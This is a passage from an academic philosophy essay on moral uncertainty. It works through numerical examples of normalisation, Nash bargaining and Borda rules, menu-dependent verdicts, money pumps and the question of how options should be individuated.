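Each of the other three applications Pareto-dominates a4, meaning it is at least as good as a4 on both theories and better on at least one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that Abdullah should choose among a1, a2 and a3 exactly as he would have if nobody had submitted a4.

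Range normalisation, which the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed, doesn't let him. The agent rescales each theory's numbers so that its worst option on the list gets 0 and its best gets 1, and then maximises expected choiceworthiness. Lockhart compares this to counting every qualified voter's ballot equally, however strongly each feels.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine another approach, which borrows from bargaining theory. Economists use that theory to predict how parties with conflicting interests will settle when all of them gain from an agreement. Here the parties are moral theories. The disagreement point gives each theory the value it would get if the bargaining failed, and an option is eligible only if it is at least as good as that point on every theory. For each eligible option, the agent takes its gain over the disagreement point on each theory, raises that gain to the power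 of her credence in the theory, and multiplies the results. The option with the highest product is the Nash bargaining solution.

This method needs no exchange rate between theories, because multiplying one theory's numbers by ten multiplies every option's product by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Unlike My Favourite Theory, it also gives the same result if the agent lists a theory twice and divides her credence between the copies, since the copies' exponents add up to the original one. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the disagreement point. When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what will happen if they fail to agree, but there is no such fact for moral theories. One natural choice gives each theory the value of its worst option on the list.

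Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain how a4 can disturb rules like these, but they don't calculate the verdicts. The figures below give them for credence 0.5 in each theory.

Without a4, values range from 10 to 20 on all-species utilitarianism and from 0 to 10 on humans-only utilitarianism. Range normalisation gives a3 values of 0.5 and 0.9, an average of 0.7. a1 and a2 each get 0 on one theory and 1 on the other, an average of 0.5, so a3 wins. Adding a4 widens the all-species range from 10 units to 70. On that theory, a1 now gets 60 ÷ 70, or 0.857, and a3 gets 65 ÷ 70, or 0.929. a3's lead there falls from 0.5 to 0.07, which is smaller than a1's unchanged lead of 0.1 on humans-only utilitarianism, so a1 wins.

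Variance normalisation behaves in much the same way. Adding a4 raises the standard deviation of the all-species numbers from 4.08 to 28.37, but that of the humans-only numbers only from 4.50 to 4.76. For the Nash solution, a4 lowers the disagreement point from (10, 0) to (−50, 0). At equal credence, an option's Nash score is the square root of the product of its gains over that point. Before a4 is added, a3 has gains of 5 and 9, with a product of 45, while a1 and a2 each have a gain of 0 on one theory. Afterwards, the product is 60 × 10 = 600 for a1 and 65 × 9 = 585 for a3, so a1 now scores higher than a3.

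| Rule | a1 | a2 | a3 | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, without a4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | a3 |
| Range, with a4 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.91 | a1 |
| Variance, without a4 | −0.20 | −0.09 | 0.30 | a3 |
| Variance, with a4 | 0.75 | −0.12 | 0.73 | a1 |
| Nash, without a4 | 0 | 0 | 6.71 | a3 |
| Nash, with a4 | 24.49 | 0 | 24.19 | a1 |

Under all three rules, adding a terrible proposal for experiments on rats (a4) changes the choice from disease eradication (a3) to cash transfers (a1). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also let the agent choose lotteries between options, but Nash bargaining still selects a3 without a4 and a1 with it.

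The margins in the table are narrow, but the effect isn't limited to people who are evenly divided. Without a4, range normalisation permits a1 if Abdullah's credence in all-species utilitarianism is below 16.7%, a3 if it is between 16.7% and 64.3%, and a2 if it is higher. With a4, the thresholds become 58.3% and 92.6%. Adding a4, an application that nobody would fund, therefore changes which application Abdullah funds at about 70% of the possible credences. In the earlier example of variance normalisation, copying an option moved the threshold by only a few percentage points.

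Adding a4 also changes what the Borda rule permits. At equal credence and without a4, the rule permits a1, a2 and a3, because all three score 0. With a4, a1 and a3 each score 1 and a2 scores 0.5, so a2 is no longer permissible. All-species utilitarianism ranks a4 below all the others, which raises their scores equally, but humans-only utilitarianism ranks a4 level with a2 and below the other two, which raises only the scores of a1 and a3. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls the Borda rule "highly and implausibly sensitive" to the inclusion of dominated options and clones.

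### Counting only undominated options

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose that Abdullah determine the range or variance, and the disagreement point, only from options that no other option dominates. Because a4 is dominated, it then has no effect on these calculations, and all three rules choose a3 whether or not anyone has submitted a4. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining and normalisation handle this problem about equally well, since the same fix is available to both.

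They don't claim that this fully secures contraction consistency. They defend a weaker condition, independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives, under which adding or removing dominated options should make no difference. They also mention an old doubt about the stronger condition, from the theory of bargaining between people. A new option may raise the most that one party could hope for, and it may then be reasonable for the settlement to change.

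The repair works as claimed, but it depends on a4 being dominated, and a very small change can alter that. Suppose the migraine research (a4) is promising enough to be worth 10.01 under humans-only utilitarianism, a hundredth of a unit more than the cash transfers. It is then the best of the four applications on that theory, so no other application dominates it and its −50 counts again. With range normalisation, a1 scores 0.928 and a3 scores 0.914. With variance normalisation, a3 is ahead of a1 by 0.176 on one theory and behind by 0.238 on the other. The Nash products are again 600 for a1 and 585 for a3. All three rules choose a1, as they did before the repair.

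The revised a4 is hardly more worth choosing than the original. It is better than cash transfers by 0.01 on one theory and worse by 60 on the other. Under range normalisation, Abdullah should prefer it to a1 only if his credence in all-species utilitarianism is below about 0.12%. Yet he should fund disease eradication if a4's value to humans is exactly 10, and cash transfers if it is 10.01. Nobody can estimate the value of medical research that precisely.

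Another way to avoid the problem with the Nash solution is to choose a different disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention two alternatives. One is the "random dictator" point, which assigns each theory the expected value, according to that theory, of picking a theory at random, with chances equal to the agent's credences, and doing whatever the chosen theory ranks highest. The other is a point that doesn't depend on the list, such as doing nothing. The table shows which of the listed applications wins at equal credence, assuming for the last row that doing nothing is worth 0 on both theories.

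| Disagreement point | Without a4 | a4 at (−50, 0) | a4 at (−50, 10.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst values on the whole list | a3 | a1 | a1 |
| Worst values among undominated options | a3 | a3 | a1 |
| Random dictator | a3 | a3 | a1 |
| Doing nothing, at (0, 0) | a3 | a3 | a3 |

Only the fixed point holds up in every column. It satisfies contraction consistency in general, because an option's product then depends only on that option. But the verdict also depends on how much each theory values doing nothing. If doing nothing is worth 0 to humans and less than −35 on the all-species theory, perhaps because animals are suffering on a huge scale, a1 beats a3 even if nobody has thought of a4. And some moral theories may not specify what counts as doing nothing.

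Normalisation has a similar fixed alternative. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish "narrow" versions of a rule, which use only the options in the decision at hand, from "broad" versions, which use all conceivable options. The score that Jason worked out once and kept was a small-scale version of the broad approach. A broad rule satisfies contraction consistency because the set of conceivable options stays the same when an application arrives or an applicant withdraws. But nobody can say what share of all conceivable options is worse than hiring C, and MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow versions, partly because people can at least approximately use them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that a broad rule's verdicts may still depend on whether the set of "all possible" options includes certain dominated ones, and their inclusion seems no more relevant there than on a short list.

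### Money pumps

The standard argument that such violations are irrational is that they make you exploitable. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean offers you a choice of contracts. You prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and you will pay $20 for each exchange. You start with A, swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. You have A again but have lost $60.

Jason would do the same if he met the applicants in pairs. When only two are compared, the Borda rule ranks C over A, B over C and A over B, and a small fee wouldn't change any of these rankings. An agency could therefore keep charging him to switch from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A.

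One objection is that Jason would foresee this and refuse the first exchange. An older money pump answers this objection by exploiting agents who use backward induction, working out what they would do at the last stage and reasoning back to the first. But it has to assume that an agent would still trust her own rationality at a stage she could reach only by acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz remove that assumption in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), with a pump in which the rational move at each stage ends the process.

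A pump of this kind for Jason could have three stages. At the first, he can hire A and pay the agency a small fee, or wait. At the second, he can hire B without a fee, or wait. At the third, he must choose between A and C, without a fee. Jason knows that at the third stage he would choose C over A, by 70 to 30. Waiting at the second stage therefore means getting C, and he prefers B to C, by 60 to 40. So waiting at the first stage means getting B, and he prefers A to B, by 70 to 30, even with the fee. He hires A and pays the fee. If he had waited twice and then hired A, he would have had the same employee without the fee, which is better on every view he takes seriously.

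MacAskill and colleagues call money-pump arguments "of dubious cogency". They cite Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016) for the claim that agents whose preferences go in a circle across different choices are not exploitable. Their reply doesn't address the newer pump, which appeared in the same year as their book.

Jason could avoid paying by applying the Borda rule to all four possible results at once. A without the fee then scores 100, C 60, B −60 and A with the fee −100, so he should plan to wait twice and then hire A. But at the third stage only A and C are left, and the same rule favors C. To carry out his plan, he has to treat the earlier stages as still relevant. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post, points out that even Gustafsson's more careful pumps assume that what it is rational to choose now doesn't depend on how the agent got here. Someone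 who rejects that assumption can violate contraction consistency without losing money, but she has to apply her rule to whole plans and then stick to them. Applying the rule to whole plans is itself a decision about which options to list.

A money pump doesn't require cyclic preferences, either. Suppose that Abdullah uses range normalisation without the repair, has equal credence in his two theories, and has provisionally awarded the grant to a1. When the migraine researchers withdraw, he is willing to pay a small administrative charge, worth 0.1 units on both theories, to move the grant to a3. When they reapply, he is willing to pay it again to move the grant back to a1. Their application is dominated, yet repeatedly withdrawing and resubmitting it would drain the fund.

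Abdullah's case illustrates one of the objections to Lockhart's principle in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (Sepielli 2013). Sepielli argues that the principle wrongly makes the ranking of two actions depend on which others are available, that it assigns inconsistent moral values, and that it can lead to dominated courses of action. MacAskill and colleagues answer the objection about inconsistent values by saying that they use normalisation only to reach a decision when theories can't be compared, not to report how the theories really compare. That is a fair answer about what the numbers mean, but Abdullah still ends up with a1 and less money.

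### Claims that depend on what is available

MacAskill has a more ambitious defence, which is that we should expect violations of contraction consistency when we adjudicate between competing claims. (The other common reason for wanting the condition, that it discourages tactical voting, has no force here, because an agent who misstates a theory's ranking deceives only herself.)

He starts with an analogy. Some people think that we should cure many broken arms rather than one person's AIDS, and a huge number of headaches rather than many broken arms, but that we should cure the one person's AIDS rather than any number of headaches. If all three options are open, they may say that we should cure the broken arms, because people with headaches have no legitimate claim while we could be curing someone of AIDS. If we can no longer cure the AIDS patient, we should cure the headaches instead. The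 option of curing the AIDS patient therefore affects what we should do, even though we would not choose it.

Jason's decision has a similar structure. When all three applicants are available, someone can object to hiring C because Jason has 60% credence that B is better than C. A supporter of C can reply that B faces the same kind of objection, since Jason has 70% credence that A is better than B. Once A withdraws, that reply is no longer available, so the objection to C is decisive and hiring B is the reasonable response to the changed situation.

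MacAskill says that C should win the three-way deadlock because it has the largest majority behind it. That can't be quite right, since A's majority over B is also 70%. The better reason is that the objection to C is the weakest. C's worst defeat is 60 to 40, against B, while A and B each lose to another option by 70 to 30. With that correction, the argument is a good defence of the Borda verdicts in Jason's case. It also shows that an option can be relevant to a choice even though nobody will take it, so contraction consistency is too strong as a general requirement.

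It gives no support to what happens in Abdullah's case. The original a4 isn't better than any other option on either theory, so nobody can object to a3 by pointing to it, and adding or withdrawing it doesn't change the claims. The revised a4 does add a claim, since it is the best application on humans-only utilitarianism, but only by 0.01. The grant moves instead because the research is worth −50 on all-species utilitarianism, which stretches that theory's scale until a3's advantage over a1 counts for very little. All-species utilitarianism loses influence over the choice between disease eradication and cash transfers because someone has proposed an experiment that it ranks far below both.

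## Moral theories whose own verdicts depend on the alternatives

Someone who is certain of one moral theory can still find that an act stops being permissible when another option is added. A rule for moral uncertainty can't cause this change, because with credence 1 in a single theory it has no other theory to weigh. Some menu dependence comes from moral views that people hold, and a rule that removed it would misrepresent those views.

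### Fruit and coffee

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argued that choices can't be judged consistent or inconsistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu discuss two of his cases in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (2009).

A guest at a party is offered a tray with several pears and one apple. He takes a pear, because it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind. If there had been two apples, he would have taken an apple. His choices violate Chernoff's condition, which says that if one option loses to another, adding more options can't make it tie with or beat the other. This condition is closely related to contraction consistency.

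In the other case, a man invites a woman he met a few hours ago to have coffee with him, and she would rather do that than go home. He then adds that they could smoke marijuana together instead, and she goes home. Without the marijuana option, which she would never have chosen, she chooses coffee over going home, so her choices violate contraction consistency itself.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that nobody can state the guest's criterion without mentioning the tray, whereas the woman's criterion, what sort of person she has coffee with, doesn't refer to the options available. The extra offer only gives her information about the man. Cases like hers don't threaten a rule for moral uncertainty, because the agent's beliefs about the facts have changed. Similarly, Abdullah could reasonably reconsider the disease eradication grant if the migraine application came from the same team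 and showed how carelessly they treat animals.

### Saving one child or two

In 2017, the philosopher Joe Horton gave a weightier example than etiquette. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) discusses a version in which two children face a deadly threat. A bystander can do nothing, lose her own arms to save one child, or lose them to save both. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so large. Saving only one seems wrong because she could save both with the same sacrifice. Yet if the second child were beyond help, saving the first would be heroic.

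These verdicts satisfy contraction consistency, because the option whose removal changes them, saving both children, is itself permissible. But they violate a more demanding condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under that axiom, if saving one child is permissible in one set of options that includes doing nothing, it must be permissible in any other set that includes it and in which doing nothing is permissible. Saving one child and doing nothing are both permissible when they are the only options, but when saving both is added, doing nothing remains permissible and saving one does not.

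Horton saw a difficulty here. Suppose the bystander dislikes one of the children and isn't going to save both. If saving one is wrong and saving neither is permissible, it seems that she ought to let both die. Pummer answers that saving one is wrong but conditionally permissible, meaning permissible given that she isn't going to save both. In effect, the conditional verdict is the verdict on the options that remain once she has ruled out saving both. A rule that returns only one permissible set per list can't give both verdicts.

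### Headaches, broken arms and a life

MacAskill defended the Borda rule by analogy with a choice between curing headaches, broken arms and one person's AIDS. The analogy relies on limited aggregation, a moral theory that allows many small claims to outweigh a large one only if each small claim is serious enough by comparison. According to *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, versions of this theory share an emphasis on the personal perspective and on how competing claims affect it. On one version, losing a finger deserves less sympathy when somebody else is dying.

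On the view in MacAskill's example, removing the option of helping the AIDS patient changes the right choice from treating the broken arms to treating the headaches. The removed option was impermissible, so here the moral theory itself violates contraction consistency, without any rule for choosing under moral uncertainty.

Horton thinks that all such views face a "fatal dilemma", and one horn is that a winning group can lose by gaining members. Suppose that a million headaches outweigh a thousand broken arms and that a thousand broken arms outweigh one life. A doctor who must choose between treating the headaches and treating the arms should treat the headaches. Now add a dying patient to the headache group. Headaches may not count at all when a life is at stake. In that case, one life is left against a thousand arms, and the doctor should treat the arms. This is a reason for low credence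 in the versions that allow this result, but a rule for moral uncertainty still has to handle theories with low but nonzero credence.

### Redescribing the option

Defenders of independence conditions usually reply that the options in such cases only appear to be the same. "Taking the last apple" differs from "taking one of two apples", and "saving one child while leaving another to die" differs from "saving the only child who can be saved". If an option's description includes what the agent refused, no option appears on both lists, so none can be permissible on one list and impermissible on the other. John Broome's influential version of this reply counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

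Without some limit of that kind, the defence proves too much. Bhattacharyya and colleagues examine the extreme case in which each option's description includes the entire list of options. No two lists then have any option in common, so it is logically impossible for any choice to violate the condition, even Sophie's decision to let five people die because a switch moves both ways.

A more restrained proposal adds only the act's moral status, so that "wrongly saving one child" and "permissibly saving one child" are two options. This also makes the condition impossible to violate, since an act counts as a new one whenever a theory's verdict on it changes. The proposal is especially awkward under moral uncertainty. On a theory that counts only lives saved, saving one child is better than saving none whether or not the other can be saved. The theories would therefore produce different lists of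 options, but a rule needs one list for all of them. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) criticises the general strategy of defending requirements of rationality by dividing outcomes more finely, which philosophers have used even for transitivity.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues prefer to make the amount of redescription explicit. For each option, they specify which lists are indistinguishable for the purpose of choosing it. For the polite guest, lists with two and three apples might be indistinguishable, while lists with one and two are not. If all lists are indistinguishable, the original condition applies unchanged. If none are, any pattern of choices satisfies it. They concede that this doesn't answer Sen, because one must know the chooser's motives to decide which lists to treat alike.

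They also reject the simpler approach of removing every option that a norm forbids. A guest who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may reasonably take the last one, even if doing so is rude. Norms that depend on which options are available can be outweighed like any others, so they fit well with a rule that weighs moral theories against one another.

### Theories without a fixed ranking

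In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney describes a moral theory partly by its choice function, which gives the permissible options in every possible set. He suggests that a choice function may be the one thing every theory must supply. Some theories also rank all conceivable acts in a single order, but limited aggregation doesn't.

Theories whose verdicts depend on the alternatives are a problem for broad rules, which secure contraction consistency by scoring every conceivable option once. If a broad rule used such a theory's verdict on the set of all conceivable options, saving one child would count as wrong even when the other can't be saved, because that set always includes saving both. Narrow rules can at least use each theory's verdict on the available options.

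Tarsney compares three ways of combining theories that supply different kinds of information. The first adds structure to the theories that supply less, as when Borda scores turn a ranking into numbers. He objects that this invents information, and he finds it hard to imagine a general method that would also cover theories whose verdicts depend on which options are available. The second discards everything except permissions, which works for any theory but ignores how much is at stake. The third, which he tentatively prefers, combines similar theories first, by whatever rule suits them, and then combines the results using only permissions.

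His example is Betty, who can save five people from a runaway truck only by firing on it, which would destroy the truck, its innocent driver and a cargo of great art. On a theory that values only pleasure and pain (credence 0.3), firing is worth −30 and holding fire −100. On a theory that also values art (0.3), firing is worth −230 and holding fire −100. A third theory permits only firing (0.25), and a fourth permits only holding fire (0.15). If each theory is counted separately, the theories that permit firing have a total credence of 0.55, against 0.45 for holding fire. If the first two theories are instead treated as one, their credence-weighted values are −78 for firing and −60 for holding fire, so their combined credence goes to holding fire, which then has 0.75 against 0.25.

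The same procedure can use Horton's verdicts about the rescue, which are already in the form of permissions. Its result will then depend on which options are listed whenever a theory that gives such verdicts has enough credence to determine that result.

### Judging whole sets of permissions

A moral theory can also attach importance to which other options are permitted, as opposed to which are available. Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, argue that ordinary rules can't account for this. They criticise a rule that minimises expected wrongness by scoring permissible options 0 and wrong ones negatively, then weighting the scores by credence.

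In one case, Sue receives $30,000. She is 99% confident that she may do what she likes with it, and has 1% credence in Peter Singer's view that she must give it all away, on which keeping it would be only a minor wrong. Giving everything away is the only option that both theories permit, so the rule requires it.

In another case, she must visit a sick friend under one theory and a lonely stranger under the other. Under each theory, making the other visit instead is only a minor wrong. Both theories also permit a person to decide for herself when her life ends. Suicide is then the only option certain to be permissible, so the rule requires it, even though she is sure that morality does not.

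Barry and Tomlin think it is a mistake to evaluate options one at a time, because a theory that entitles people to a range of choices treats a permission differently from a requirement. They instead score every possible set of permitted options and permit everything in the best set. On each theory, a set's score is the average wrongness of its members plus a penalty if the set is too restrictive. In their example, Theory 1 permits A but counts B as mildly wrong (−1) and C as seriously wrong (−20). Theory 2 permits all three and assigns value to having a range of options.

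| Permitted set | Theory 1 (credence 0.4) | Theory 2 (credence 0.6) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| A and B | −0.5 | −2 | −1.4 |
| A, B and C | −7 | 0 | −2.8 |

The agent may therefore do A or B. The older rule would have required A.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the objection counts demandingness twice. If a theory is too demanding, that is a reason to have less credence in it, and it shouldn't also count against the rule. They add that someone like Sue should have some credence that giving is slightly wrong, because she has reasons to benefit herself and her family. They estimate that saving a child through charity costs about $3,200. Most people would think it wrong not to pay that much to remove even a one-in-ten chance that a child in front of them drowns. So if Singer is right, refusing to give is at least ten times as bad as giving would be if he is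 mistaken, and a credence of 0.1 in his view is enough to require giving. The intuition is less clear at a one-in-a-hundred chance, so someone with credence below 1% may keep the money, and Sue is right at that threshold.

This rescues the ordinary rule for many real people, but only by changing Sue's beliefs. If she has no credence that giving is wrong, the rule still requires her to hand over everything. Barry and Tomlin also doubt that family duties would help much, since most theories that include them would still let a comfortable person give away most of a windfall.

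Barry and Tomlin's own proposal has more serious problems. MacAskill and colleagues find it unclear and object that it requires moral assessments of sets of options and treats a moral theory's demandingness as morally bad. Barry and Tomlin admit that they don't know whether scores for sets and scores for options can be measured on the same scale. They also describe a case in which two sets tie for best. An agent free to pick either set can in practice do anything in their union, although the union scores worse than either set.

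The averaging is also vulnerable to splitting. Suppose the agent lists five versions of A that no theory distinguishes, and Theory 2's penalties stay as they were. The full set now averages −21 ÷ 7 = −3 on Theory 1 and scores −1.2 overall, which is higher than the set without C, at about −1.27. C becomes permissible because the agent has described A in more detail, despite a credence of 0.4 that C is seriously wrong.

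### Which changes come from the theories

When a verdict changes with the list of options, the agent can ask whether the two lists differ morally on any theory she finds credible. To check, she can keep each theory's verdicts on the shared options as they were on the first list, then apply the rule for moral uncertainty to the second. If the change remains, the rule produced it; otherwise, it came from a theory.

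Suppose the bystander has credence 0.8 in Horton's verdicts and 0.2 in a theory on which each child saved is worth 5, and that she maximises expected choiceworthiness with a common unit. When she can save only one child, doing nothing scores 0 on both theories, while saving one scores 0 on the first and 5 on the second, so saving one wins by 1 to 0. When she can save both, saving one becomes wrong on the first theory. If it scores −10 there, its expected score falls to −7, below doing nothing at 0, and saving both is best at 2. If the first theory's score for saving one stayed at 0, its expected score would still be 1, above doing nothing. The reversal therefore comes from the change in the first theory's verdict, and maximising expected choiceworthiness is right to reflect that change.

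Adding a second way for Sophie to flick the switch reverses the Borda verdict, even though each theory's ranking of flicking, pushing and doing nothing stays the same. Abdullah's theories likewise assign the same numbers to cash transfers and disease eradication whether or not anyone submits the migraine proposal.

Jason's verdict also changes while every view's ranking of B and C stays fixed, so the Borda rule produced that change too. This kind of change needs its own defence, such as MacAskill's appeal to competing claims.

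An agent might also have a very small credence in an odd theory on which it matters morally that a switch moves both ways. The two lists would then differ according to that theory, but this wouldn't justify the reversal. At credence 0.1%, the theory could add at most 0.3 points to any Borda score on Sophie's four-option list, whereas the score for doing nothing rose by 20.

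## What counts as one option

Sophie's list has three entries if flicking the switch counts as one option and four if flicking it left and flicking it right count separately, and the Borda rule gives a different verdict on each list. If one of these lists were correct, the verdict from the other would rest on a mistake. Moral philosophers have looked for a correct way to list options since the 1960s, because even someone who is certain of a single theory can get contradictory verdicts from it by describing her acts in different ways.

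### Any act, under any description

In *The Alternatives and Consequences of Actions* (1966), Lars Bergström called a list an alternative-set if its acts exclude one another and the agent can't avoid doing one of them. MacAskill and colleagues put the same two conditions on options. An agent has many such lists at once. Gustafsson's *Binary act consequentialism* (2024) illustrates this with a case about walking.

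Suppose we can list someone's options either as walking and not walking, or as three options: walking and talking, walking in silence, and not walking. Walking and talking has the best outcome and walking in silence the worst, but if she walked, she wouldn't talk. On the first list, she ought not to walk, because she would do so in silence. On the second list, not walking is wrong, because walking and talking is better. If every list counts, not walking is both obligatory and wrong.

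Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, argues that this problem affects any theory that gives weight to consequences, not only consequentialism. In his example, a doctor can inject a patient with the proper dose of a drug, inject an improper dose, which would kill him, or not inject him. She despises the patient's race, and if she injected him at all, she would choose the improper dose. If each option is judged by its consequences, she must give the proper dose and must not inject him, although giving the proper dose requires injecting him.

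Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter hold in "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986), as quoted in the blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), that the right set of options depends on which question you want answered. On their view, you find out whether to walk by comparing walking with not walking, but you find out what to do at a given time by comparing the most specific acts available then. Gustafsson objects that the answers still conflict, since not walking is wrong on the second comparison but not on the first.

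Gustafsson's own solution compares each act only with not doing it. The walker then ought not to walk, but she also ought to walk and talk, and she can't do both. If she walked and talked, however, she would no longer have the first obligation. It would no longer be true that she would walk in silence, so walking would be better than not walking. Gustafsson proves that an agent who takes the best course of action open to her does nothing wrong.

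The proof assumes that there is a best course of action, but under moral uncertainty there may not be one. Suppose Jason's credences favour applicant B over C, A over B and C over A, and he is going to hire C. If he doesn't hire B, he will hire C, so he ought to hire B. But if he were going to hire B, he ought to hire A instead, and if he were going to hire A, he ought to hire C, so whoever he hires, he ought to have hired someone else.

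### Maximally specific acts

A more popular answer, maximalism, allows only maximally specific acts on the list. An act is maximally specific if the agent can't add any further voluntary act to it. Baking a pie isn't maximally specific, because the baker could make it a pumpkin pie. Baking a pumpkin pie isn't either, because she could then take it to her family's Thanksgiving dinner. A less specific act is permissible if some permissible, maximally specific act includes it. The doctor may inject her patient because she may inject him with the proper dose, and the contradiction disappears because only one list of options counts.

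Gustafsson's *Combinative consequentialism and the problem of act versions* (2014) objects that two courses of action can include the same acts and still differ in value. Portmore's version of the objection is a game with two boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other closed. A player first agrees to play and later takes either the open box or both. When she agrees, the closed box may, for all she knows, contain a debt of a million dollars. Before she chooses, she learns that it contains $1 if she intended to take both boxes when she agreed to play, and $1,000,001 otherwise. A player who waits for this news before deciding to take both boxes leaves with $1,001,001. A reckless player who intended to take both from the start leaves with $1,001. Both players agreed to play and took both boxes, so we can't distinguish the cautious course from the reckless one by listing voluntary acts.

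Gustafsson proposes instead that the alternatives are all the complete combinations of acts that the agent can perform together. Portmore keeps maximalism and adds forming intentions to the list, although people can't form intentions at will. His reply works for the boxes, but it creates more trouble for a rule that counts options. Sophie could form the intention to flick the switch now or a second from now, and her theories would rank the two equally, so each way of flicking it would have further duplicates.

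### What the agent can decide now

A fully specific description of an act can also include facts that the agent doesn't know. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) gives an example in which you find a shrub on a walk and wonder whether to eat one of its berries. It is a blueberry bush, but for all you know, the berries are poisonous tutsan berries. "Eat a blueberry" accurately describes something you can do. If it were on your list of options, it would look safe even if you were almost sure that the berries were tutsan, because blueberries aren't poisonous. A description can also be too vague. "Eat something" doesn't distinguish eating the berry from eating a cracker in your bag.

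Schwarz also quotes a case from Brian Hedden. Jane is hiking and comes to a fast-flowing creek. She can in fact wade across, and that would be best, but the water is up to mid-thigh and she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden denies that she ought to wade across.

In "Options and the Subjective Ought", a chapter of *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) sets three requirements for what counts as an option. The subjective ought concerns what you should do given your beliefs about the world, even if they are false. You must be able to take each of your options, you must believe that you are able to, and your beliefs and desires alone must determine what your options are. He concludes that your options are all and only the decisions you can make now. Jane, for example, may believe that she can decide to try to cross even though she doubts that she can cross.

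On this view, sequences of actions are not options, so an agent isn't irrational merely because her choices over time add up to a loss. That would excuse Jason for paying the agency a fee he could have avoided. It would also weaken his best defence, which was to apply the Borda rule to whole plans and stick to the winner. A whole plan isn't an option on this view, because he can decide on it now but can't yet take its later steps.

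The most serious objection is that Hedden's requirements can't all hold. Suppose that someone is secretly watching Jane and would intervene in her brain if she were about to decide to turn back. She can't make that decision, so it isn't one of her options. Another hiker has exactly the same beliefs and desires, but nobody is watching her. If beliefs and desires determine the options, deciding to turn back isn't an option for her either. The same argument applies to every decision that anyone could make, so nobody has any options. Hedden could give up the requirement that beliefs and desires determine the options, but then an agent might not be able to tell what her options are.

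This answer also doesn't settle how many options Sophie has. She can decide to flick the switch left or decide to flick it right, and perhaps she can also decide just to flick it, without choosing a direction. If she has never noticed that the switch moves both ways, she may have only this last option.

Schwarz states two conditions that would settle which options belong on the list. First, for anything an agent can bring about by a decision, there must be an option that would bring it about if she chose it, so Sophie's list must distinguish left from right. Second, no option may entail another, so "flick the switch" must be removed. Together, these conditions rule out the three-entry list that gave the sensible verdict. But Schwarz doesn't think such conditions identify a correct list in general. The demand for enough detail to tell acts apart often conflicts with the demand to leave out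 what the agent doesn't know, and then there seems to be no adequate list. He suggests that models of rational choice use "virtual" options, which correspond to the available decisions but don't transparently describe them. These would be hard to rank morally, since moral theories evaluate acts by what the acts involve.

### Judging a merged option

Any list of options short enough to write down merges acts that some theory distinguishes, so the agent needs a way to judge the merged option. Suppose Priya holds the records of a medical study. She can publish the data, share the full records privately with one hospital, or seal them. "Publish the data" covers publishing with the patients' names and publishing without them. She has credence in a privacy theory, which forbids publishing the names, and in a benefit theory, which favors publishing them because doctors could use them to follow up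 with the patients.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 60% | Publish without names, seal, share with the hospital, publish with names |
| Benefit | 40% | Publish with names, share with the hospital, publish without names, seal |

With all four acts on the list, the Borda rule permits only publishing without names, which scores 140. Sharing with the hospital scores −20, and the other two score −60 each.

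If Priya lists "publish the data" as a single option, she can place it in each theory's ranking by the version that theory ranks higher, the version it ranks lower, or the version she would actually carry out. Suppose she would leave the names in, because removing them is tedious and she would keep putting it off.

| "Publish the data" judged by | Publish | Share with the hospital | Seal | Permissible |
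|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its best version on each theory | 200 | −120 | −80 | Publish |
| Its worst version on each theory | −120 | 80 | 40 | Share with the hospital |
| What Priya would do | −40 | 0 | 40 | Seal |

Each way of judging the merged option permits something different. The last two rows give different verdicts on sharing and sealing, although each theory ranks those two options the same way in both rows. In the second row, the benefit theory ranks publishing between them, which widens the gap in favour of sharing. In the third, it ranks publishing above both.

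Philosophers have argued about the first and third methods since the 1970s, mostly using Holly Smith's case of Professor Procrastinate. In Jackson and Pargetter's version, a journal invites him to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, second best if he declined, and worst if he accepted and never wrote it. Gustafsson gives these outcomes the values 3, 2 and 1. The professor can write the review, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off.

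Possibilists judge accepting by the best he could do afterwards, which is worth 3, so they think he ought to accept. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, judge it by what he would do afterwards, which is worth 1, so they think he ought to decline.

The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice can lead to disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes a variant in which a professor agrees to comment on a student's job talk but never does, and the student gets no job offers and commits suicide. Possibilism still obliges the professor to agree. Possibilists reply that this is her unconditional obligation, and that she may also have a conditional obligation to decline, given that she wouldn't write the comments. Pummer said something similar about the bystander who isn't going to save both children.

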